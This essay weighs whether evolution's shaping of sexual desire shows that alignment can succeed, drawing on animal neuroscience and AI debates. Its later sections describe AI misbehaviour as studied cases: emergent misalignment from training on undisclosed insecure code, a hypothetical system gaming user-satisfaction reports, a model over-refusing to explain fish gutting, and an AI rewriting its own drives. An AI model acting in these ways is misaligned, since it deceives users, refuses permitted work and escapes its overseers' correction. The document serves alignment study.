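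Work on mice shows some of what early hormones do. The enzyme aromatase converts testosterone into oestrogen inside the brain, and *Synaptic, cellular, and circuit mechanisms underlying sex differences in behaviors* describes this conversion as critical for the survival of neurons in the male BNST. Billing, Correia and colleagues (2020), in *Synaptic Connections of Aromatase Circuits in the Medial Amygdala Are Sex Specific*, found that the connections of aromatase neurons in the medial amygdala, which receives chemical signals from other mice, also differ between the sexes. Once formed, some of this circuitry can work without adult hormones. In the 2019 Stanford study, BNST neurons in castrated males still responded differently to males and females.

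Puberty can therefore activate existing wiring. *Estrogen Receptor Alpha–Expressing Neurons in Bed Nucleus of the Stria Terminalis* explains that the hormone selectively changes gene activity in cells with matching receptors. This means one simple signal can have many effects. For example, Neuroscience News reports that a group of neurons in female mice became highly active during the fertile part of the cycle, when the females also sought out males more and rejected them less.

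Millidge also says that hormones cannot make precise changes to synaptic wiring, which is too strong. In 2019 Sayaka Inoue and colleagues found that one pathway in the female mouse hypothalamus has about three times as many connections during the fertile phase as at other times in the five-day cycle, and that oestrogen signalling regulates the change. Hormones can evidently rewire a circuit quickly where genes have prepared particular cells to respond. But the pathway is the same in every female, whatever she has learned, so Millidge's main point still holds.

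The closest human test comes from people with *isolated GnRH deficiency*, whose hypothalamus releases too little of the hormone that prompts the testes or ovaries to work. Some reach adulthood without going through puberty. Treatment then supplies sex hormones to a brain that has been learning about the world for twenty years or more. In men with very low testosterone, testosterone treatment usually increases sexual interest, often within weeks, which fits the idea of a late switch.

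This is not a clean experiment, though, because such patients may also have had unusually low hormone levels late in pregnancy and soon after birth, so some organizing effects could be missing. They also know what the treatment is for and have spent years hearing about sex from other people. A change in desire after treatment would show that the hormone matters, but not whether it activated old circuitry, made certain experiences more rewarding, or did both.

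This premise needs narrowing. The late signal is simple, but it may depend on elaborate preparation that began before birth. Byrnes's account, Cannell's account and shard theory all allow for that preparation.

### How much early learning matters

Millidge's remaining premise fits the biological evidence least well. In 1998, Keith Kendrick and colleagues reported in *Nature* on an experiment in which sheep raised newborn goats and goats raised newborn lambs. The young animals lived in mixed flocks, so they also met many of their own species. As adults, the males strongly preferred females of their foster mother's species, and still did after three years of living only with their own species. Fostering changed the females' preferences less, and they went back to preferring their own species within a year or two.

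Being raised by foster mothers changed what the sex drive was aimed at without removing the drive. This dependence on experience would normally go unnoticed, because nearly every lamb is raised by a sheep. Selection didn't have to produce a drive that worked regardless of early learning, because almost every animal would learn what the drive depended on.

The male result is close to what proxy matching predicts, while the female result looks more like the gradual change that shard theory predicts. Humans may differ, since sheep and goats depend on their mothers differently and don't grow up with stories about romance.

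The human evidence about early experience mostly concerns relatives. In the nineteenth century, Edvard Westermarck proposed that people who live closely together from early childhood lose sexual interest in each other as adults. A genome can't encode who a person's siblings are, but shared upbringing could serve as a rough sign of kinship. Marriage records from Israeli kibbutzim seem to support the idea, because adults raised in the same communal peer group very rarely married each other. Arthur Wolf found similar evidence in Taiwan, where some families adopted a girl and later married her to their son. These couples had fewer children and more divorces than couples who had met as adults.

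Both findings have other possible explanations. Kibbutz members may have avoided such marriages because of social pressure, and when Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai later interviewed adults who had grown up there, most did not describe any aversion. The Taiwanese marriages had low status, and the adopted girls had often had a hard childhood. Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides (2007) surveyed about 600 adults. Those who had lived longer with a sibling in childhood tended to report more disgust at the idea of incest. For older siblings, though, the best cue was having seen their mother care for the younger one as a baby. That would fit Cannell's proposal well, since both cues are crude but usually accurate. But the survey shows a correlation in what people say, and siblings who live together longer may also learn the taboo better.

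### Experience after the drive appears

Adult experience also changes whom an animal wants. If a rat's first sexual experiences are with partners carrying an added scent, it later prefers partners with that scent, even if rats normally avoid it. Pairing a male's first exposure to a scented female with an injection of morphine or oxytocin can produce the same preference. The review *Behavioral, Neural, and Molecular Mechanisms of Conditioned Mate Preference* describes lasting changes in the brain after sexual reward, including a stronger dopamine response. Shard theory predicts this kind of learning, since the scent doesn't have to be an innate sexual cue for the rat to learn to prefer it.

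Even the hypothalamus changes with experience. In *Social behaviour shapes hypothalamic neural ensemble representations of conspecific sex*, Remedios, Kennedy and colleagues (2017) used miniature microscopes to record neurons in a part of the male mouse hypothalamus that controls mating and fighting. On the first day, male and female visitors activated overlapping groups of cells. By the third day, after five short meetings a day with each sex, the correlation between the two patterns had fallen almost to zero in five of the seven mice. The patterns never separated in the other two mice, which never mated or fought.

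Smell alone was not enough to separate the patterns, which still overlapped after three days in three further mice that could sniff visitors but not mount or attack them. Half an hour of free contact with a female separated the patterns by the next day in the two mice analysed, but the same time with a male had no such effect in two others. The numbers are very small, and the team had left out one mouse from each group, including one that failed to mate.

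Mounting began before the patterns clearly separated, which helps Millidge's case, because it means the males did not need fully distinct responses to the two sexes in this area before they tried to mate. Remedios and colleagues suggest that the circuits further along may be hardwired, with sexual experience directing them towards appropriate targets. Their suggestion is harder to reconcile with the Stanford finding that BNST neurons in inexperienced males already distinguished the sexes. Perhaps the distinction exists in the BNST first and the hypothalamus learns to use it. But *Neural and Hormonal Control of Sexual Behavior* notes that experience also shapes the separate responses to males and females in the medial amygdala, so learning isn't confined to one late stage.

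The experiments on scented rats and on these mice provide little evidence about the years before puberty, since the experience that changed the animals was sexual and came in adulthood. They are evidence against Millidge's suggestion that genes direct desire at particular individuals without any specific experience. The sheep and goat results are evidence against the broader premise that early learning hardly matters. At least in some mammals, early learning does matter for the target of the drive, though it may well matter little for whether a drive appears at all. Proxy matching best explains the lasting effect of a foster mother, but explaining why a rat can come to prefer a scent also requires something like shard theory's learning from reward.

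## Whether this is successful alignment, and whether it carries over to AI

One reader of Millidge's post could not see how it demonstrated alignment. The reader argued that if evolution's goal is genetic fitness, then sexuality is an imperfect *proxy*, something that tended to go along with fitness but isn't aimed at it. In replies in the same discussion, Millidge treats sexual desire itself as the target.

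Each of them is right about a different target, since people in modern conditions still want sex but have far fewer children. According to Robert Wright's *The Moral Animal*, quoted by Econlib (2010), people evolved to love sex and to love their babies once they arrived, so selection did not have to make them want babies in advance. Contraception can therefore separate the two, because it lets people satisfy their desire for sex without having babies to love.

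An AI developer has to care about both targets. Suppose a company gave a system a strong and lasting desire for users to say they were satisfied. Judged by the desire alone, this would be as great a success as the sex drive. But the company wanted users to be satisfied, and the system might find an easier way to get them to say so. Another reader doubted that a drive as strong as sex would put anyone in a good position. That reader gave no reason, but people set sex aside for work, religion or a quiet life, and a powerful AI that set human welfare aside as often would be alarming.

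### The success rate, pornography and birth rates

Millidge's figure of more than 95 per cent holds for sexual identity but not for attraction. *Sexual identity, attraction and behaviour in Britain* (Geary and colleagues, 2018) analysed a 2010–2012 survey of about 15,000 people. About 2.5 per cent of men and 2.4 per cent of women identified as gay, lesbian or bisexual. More had had sex with someone of their own sex (5.5 and 6.1 per cent), and still more had felt some same-sex attraction (6.5 and 11.5 per cent).

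But many of those people are also attracted to the opposite sex, which is what matters for reproduction. In Gallup's 2024 interviews with American adults, 9.3 per cent identified as LGBTQ+, but more than half of these were bisexual, and only about 3.4 per cent of all adults identified as gay or lesbian. Anthony Bogaert estimated in 2004 that about 1 per cent of British people had never felt sexual attraction to anyone. Adding the 3.4 and 1 per cent gives roughly 4.4 per cent, so Millidge's figure just holds. The sum is crude because the data come from different countries and decades. "Deviation" here refers only to distance from reproduction and is not a judgment of the people concerned.

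Millidge's remark that pornography has changed sexual behaviour surprisingly little now looks weaker. Grant Bailey and Brad Wilcox of the Institute for Family Studies reported in 2025 that 37 per cent of American adults under 65 had sex weekly in 2024, down from 55 per cent in 1990. Among those aged 18 to 29, the share who had gone a year without sex doubled between 2010 and 2024, to 24 per cent. Pornography may have contributed, but so may the fall in the number of young people living with a partner. The figures also don't measure desire, and people can have less sex without wanting it less.

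Birth rates have changed far more. The United Nations put world fertility in 2024 at 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990, with more than half of all countries below the 2.1 needed to keep a population stable. South Korea's rate was about 0.75.

Several readers objected to counting same-sex attraction as a failure. They pointed out that sex also bonds people socially, and that bisexual women might have had an advantage in raising children. One cited a finding that each older brother makes a man about a third more likely to be gay, which would fit a pattern in which later sons help to raise their siblings' children. A sceptic replied that a child carries half of a parent's genes but only a quarter of an uncle's, so an uncle who gives up one child needs his siblings to have two extra. Someone answered that this is only a third of a child each if he has six siblings.

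Millidge found none of these theories very convincing and said he had assumed the worst case for evolution. He added that if selection did tune the proportion of same-sex attraction, its alignment would be even more impressive. That is true, but the same argument can count any departure from reproduction as a success, so it needs independent evidence that the departure helped.

### Evolution as a warning and as a success

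Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use evolution as a warning in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' summary of the book (2025), their example is sweetness. Selection favoured people who sought energy-rich food, but it did so by making them enjoy sugar. Once people had enough control over their surroundings, they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI trained to win human approval to develop preferences as far from human welfare as sucralose is from sugar.

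Soares had made the same argument about sex in an earlier passage, which *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023) quotes. Apes could not reason about genetic fitness, so they had sex because it felt good. Humans can reason about it, but they invented condoms instead of starting to have sex for the sake of fitness. Soares uses the term *sharp left turn* for a jump in ability that alignment fails to keep up with.

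Cannell, whose proxy matching theory appeared earlier, thinks the opposite is true. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he sets the success of a typical great ape species at 1 and puts humans above 10,000. He argues that if intelligence usually broke the link with reproduction, the fossil record should contain the remains of intelligent species that died out. He adds that contraception is at least 5,000 years old, that some people consciously want descendants, and that genes for this desire would spread if the other drives failed too often.

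*The evolution argument sucks* goes further, suggesting that fewer humans might be alive today if our distant ancestors had felt a stronger drive to reproduce, because other human motives led to the things that made large populations possible.

The main objection in the comments on Cannell's post was that selection does not favour large populations. It favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals. One commenter imagined a gene that helps its carriers slightly but harms the whole species a little with every copy. Let *p* be the share of the population that carries it. Carriers have 1 + *s* times as many offspring as other individuals, and the harm multiplies everyone's offspring by 1 − *cp*. The harm falls on everyone equally, so it cancels out of the comparison, and the next generation's share is

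p′ = p(1 + s) / (1 + sp)

This is larger than *p* for any positive *s* until everyone has the gene. At that point the gene has succeeded completely by the relative measure, but if *s* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.2, the population changes by a factor of 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 each generation, which means it shrinks by 12 per cent.

Cannell replied that selection also acts on larger groups, and that organisms have evolved defences against genes that spread even though they harm the organism. He also thinks the choice of measure doesn't matter, because humans are not a failure by any reasonable one. His critics answered that humans do fail by the critics' measure, because people knowingly have fewer children than they could. Some commenters expected groups with high birth rates to eventually replace the others, while another thought culture now changes too quickly for genes to catch up.

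Cannell has the stronger case on the historical record, but his standard is lenient for engineers. He says evolution's safeguards can fail in many individuals, even most, without mattering to the species. A developer who builds one extremely powerful system can't rely on others to make up for its failure. Millidge's 95 per cent has the same problem, since it is a good rate across billions of people but a frightening one for a single machine that nobody can correct.

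Evolution may also not be the right comparison. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes points out that evolution worked in two steps, first designing innate drives, which then shaped desires over a lifetime. He expects AI programmers to write the reward function themselves, which removes a step. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), likewise argues that the human leap in ability had causes peculiar to evolution. These differences support Millidge's optimism only a little, since Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows what reward function to write.

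### Failures that need no new environment

Scott Alexander argued in his 2023 post on fetishes that failures that depend on a change in circumstances, such as condoms and sucralose, are the less interesting ones. Women had feet in the ancestral environment too, so modern life doesn't explain why a man is attracted mainly to feet. In Alexander's explanation, the genome supplies a rough set of cues, such as curves and smooth skin, and each brain has to guess the category behind them. Most people arrive at something close to reproductive sex, but others generalise from the same cues to something else, such as latex, which is smoother than any skin.

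The process in this hypothesis resembles a duckling imprinting on a pair of boots. Alexander presents his particular stories as speculation, and *Highlights From The Comments On Fetishes* (2023) includes some alternative explanations. One reader proposed that fetishes exaggerate ordinary signals of dominance and submission. Byrnes suggested that physical arousal from any source can contribute to sexual arousal. Alexander objected that hardly anyone has a fetish for stubbing their toe, and he thinks the arousal must also resemble sex in some other way.

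The evidence for Alexander's account is thin. The researcher Aella found in her surveys that adults who had been spanked as children reported more erotic interest in spanking, as the account predicts. But spanking has become much rarer, so people with this interest should be older on average, and they are not. In *More Thoughts On Critical Windows* (2023), Alexander compares early experience to the start of an AI training run, when each example changes the system a lot. An early accident could then create a preference that later experience is too weak to undo. He admits that this does not explain why most such accidents have no lasting effect.

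Alexander doubts that AI developers need evolution's method, because it is unreliable and solves a problem they do not have. Evolution controls a child's genes but not its experiences, whereas developers can train a system directly on whatever they like. This is a strong objection to Millidge's proposal to copy the mechanism, but a weaker one to his existence proof. Direct training still has to attach value to the intended concept, and fetishes arise when the examples fit more than one concept. Alexander himself wonders whether evolution has in some sense solved interpretability, the problem of finding out what a trained network's internal parts represent.

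### Whether the drive would survive editing

Another reader thought the human case worked only because people are bad at changing themselves, and that it would soon stop working for an AI able to rewrite its own code. Millidge agreed that humans are not completely robust to self-modification. But he suspects that sexual desire is at least partly *reflectively stable*, meaning that people who could edit it would mostly choose to keep it. He thinks some would remove it, and others would experiment or remove whatever embarrassed them. He proposed giving early systems drives as robust as ours, and then either restricting self-improvement or building more stable drives before it began.

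Nobody can run that test on people. Another difficulty, raised in a comment on *Foom & Doom 2*, is that some preferences concern only the agent's own conduct. An AI that merely dislikes committing murder need not build a successor with the same dislike, but one that wants more people to be alive has a reason to pass that aim on. Sexual desire mostly concerns a person's own conduct, so it gives people little reason to make sure that a successor wants sex too. Byrnes replied that an AI could instead want the world to keep a certain property continuously, such as humans remaining in charge, and that this desire would carry over to successors.

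### Millidge's move from instinct to culture

Millidge's later work relies much less on the sex drive. His reading guide to his blog leaves the sexuality post out of its core sequence, which includes his 2023 essay on the anatomy of human values. In a footnote to that essay, Millidge says that the study of innate reward circuits is perhaps where he disagrees most strongly with Byrnes. If values come mostly from language, as he argues there, developers do not need to rebuild the brainstem, because a system trained on human writing will pick up the relevant concepts.

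The remaining tasks are to get the system to care about them, and then to keep it from finding and exploiting errors in its own idea of what is good. Millidge considered the first the most uncertain, and he had raised the same problem about puberty. His early evidence came from ChatGPT, which would write a heroic song about Joe Biden but not one about Donald Trump. He doubted that anyone had trained it on that pair of requests, and guessed that it had generalised from a broad political association.

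In more recent comments on LessWrong, Millidge goes further and argues that the compassion many people now feel for strangers must owe a lot to reasoning and culture. His evidence is that slavery troubled almost nobody for most of history, even among people who saw it every day. He says he would rather be ruled by a being with the morality of Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's models, than by a randomly chosen human.

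He also suspects that values are low-dimensional, meaning that a few independent scales capture most of what people judge good or bad. He guesses that fewer than ten scales would account for 95 per cent of the variation in moral ratings across a long list of possible actions. This would make alignment easier, because there would be only a few scales to get right. His main evidence is a series of experiments on language models.

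### Training one behaviour and changing the rest

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it answered programming requests with insecure code and did not mention the flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on selected questions unrelated to programming, while the original model never did. When the training requests explained that the insecure code was for a security class, the effect disappeared. The code was just as flawed, so the model must have been learning something about the kind of assistant that would write it.

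Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Emergent Misalignment* (2025), noticed that the resulting behaviour is stereotyped. The models do whatever sounds most evil, with no sign of strategy. This fits Millidge's view quite well, because a model could only have learned how a stock villain behaves from human culture.

The effect also occurs in small models. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes nine models, with between half a billion and 32 billion parameters, all of which became broadly misaligned on every dataset tried. One of the smallest gave misaligned answers up to 9 per cent of the time, while 95 per cent of its answers were coherent. Google's Gemma models were more resistant than the others.

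Many of these experiments use a small add-on called a low-rank adapter, which Soligo (2025) describes in a set of slides. Training leaves the model's original table of weights *W* alone and adds a correction:

W′ = W + BA

*W* is an *n* × *n* matrix, *B* is *n* × *r*, and *A* is *r* × *n*, with *r* far smaller than *n*. When *r* = 1, the correction can push that layer's output along only one direction, though by an amount that depends on the input. If *W* is 5,000 × 5,000, it has 25 million weights, while a correction with *r* = 1 needs only 10,000 numbers. Corrections this small can produce emergent misalignment. Soligo's group also used a direction taken from one misaligned model to suppress misalignment in others trained on different data.

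Training a model to write bad code can make it bad in general. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that a model can learn to write bad code without becoming bad in general, but they had to add a penalty to training to get this narrow solution. The general solution fitted the training data better, held up better when disturbed, and had more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text. In effect, the model already had a concept of being bad in general, and using it was easier than learning a special case for code.

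This closely resembles puberty. In both cases, a late signal that carries little information reaches a system that has already learned a great deal, attaches to a concept the system learned for itself, and changes behaviour in situations the signal never covered. Whoever sends the signal does not need to know where the concept is. Millidge hopes that the same process can also work in the other direction, producing "emergent alignment". Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the original experiment, discusses the possibility that good behaviour also generalises in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi (2026).

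The claim about dimensions is weaker. A reader objected that a single direction can represent how good something is while the rest of the network computes it. Millidge conceded that he had been a bit glib. He now says that a model's concept of goodness lies in how its weights connect that direction to everything else, and that this cannot be enormous, since a model with eight billion parameters fits in about eight gigabytes. That figure is a generous upper limit because it covers all of the model's weights.

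Yudkowsky and Soares count emergent misalignment as minor good news. On their book's website, they argue that the direction probably points at things that correlate with goodness, such as social approval, rather than at goodness itself. To show how crude it can be, they cite a model that refused to explain how to gut a fish, calling this unethical. They also distinguish having a concept of goodness from being driven by it. If slight training can turn a model from virtue to vice, the model has some further machinery that selects its role, and nobody knows how to keep that machinery directed at one concept through large changes in ability and circumstances.

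Two 2026 reports from Anthropic address whether good behaviour learned in one setting carries over to others. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Misbehaviour then fell almost to zero on a test that put the models themselves in fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped. Training on cases that resembled the test improved results on the test but not in separate audits. But in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts.

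So good behaviour can spread, but less dependably than Millidge's hope requires. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of training examples matters a great deal. Examples close to the test can teach a model merely to pass it, while examples in which the model advises somebody else may draw on the general concept. Evolution had many generations to settle on cues that picked out the right concept in most children, whereas developers are still finding out which examples do this in a model.

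### Where brains and language models part

Byrnes thinks that language models seem decent because they learn to predict human text during pretraining, and their predictions are also their behaviour. He sees no counterpart to this in the brain. A person who watches somebody join a queue learns what that person is doing, but joins it only if they want to. Byrnes supposes that a model has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of producing a difficult proof before any training, 0.1 per cent after pretraining and 30 per cent after all later training. Measured in bits, pretraining accounts for about 156 of the 164 bits of this increase. Later training mostly selects among human patterns that the model has already learned.

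If that is right, making a language model kind is easier than what the genome does at puberty, because the kind behaviour already exists and only needs to become more common. It also means that success with such models is weak evidence about systems that learn mainly from reward. Byrnes expects advanced AI to learn that way, and worries that heavier use of reinforcement learning is already pushing language models towards it. For those systems the brain is the better comparison, and Millidge's original question about the sex drive matters more than his later answer about culture.

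The sex drive also has support that a trained model usually lacks. Hormones and hardcoded circuitry keep producing arousal and reward throughout adult life, long after the desire first forms. A language model's training signal normally stops when the company releases it, so any values it has learned then have to last without such reinforcement.
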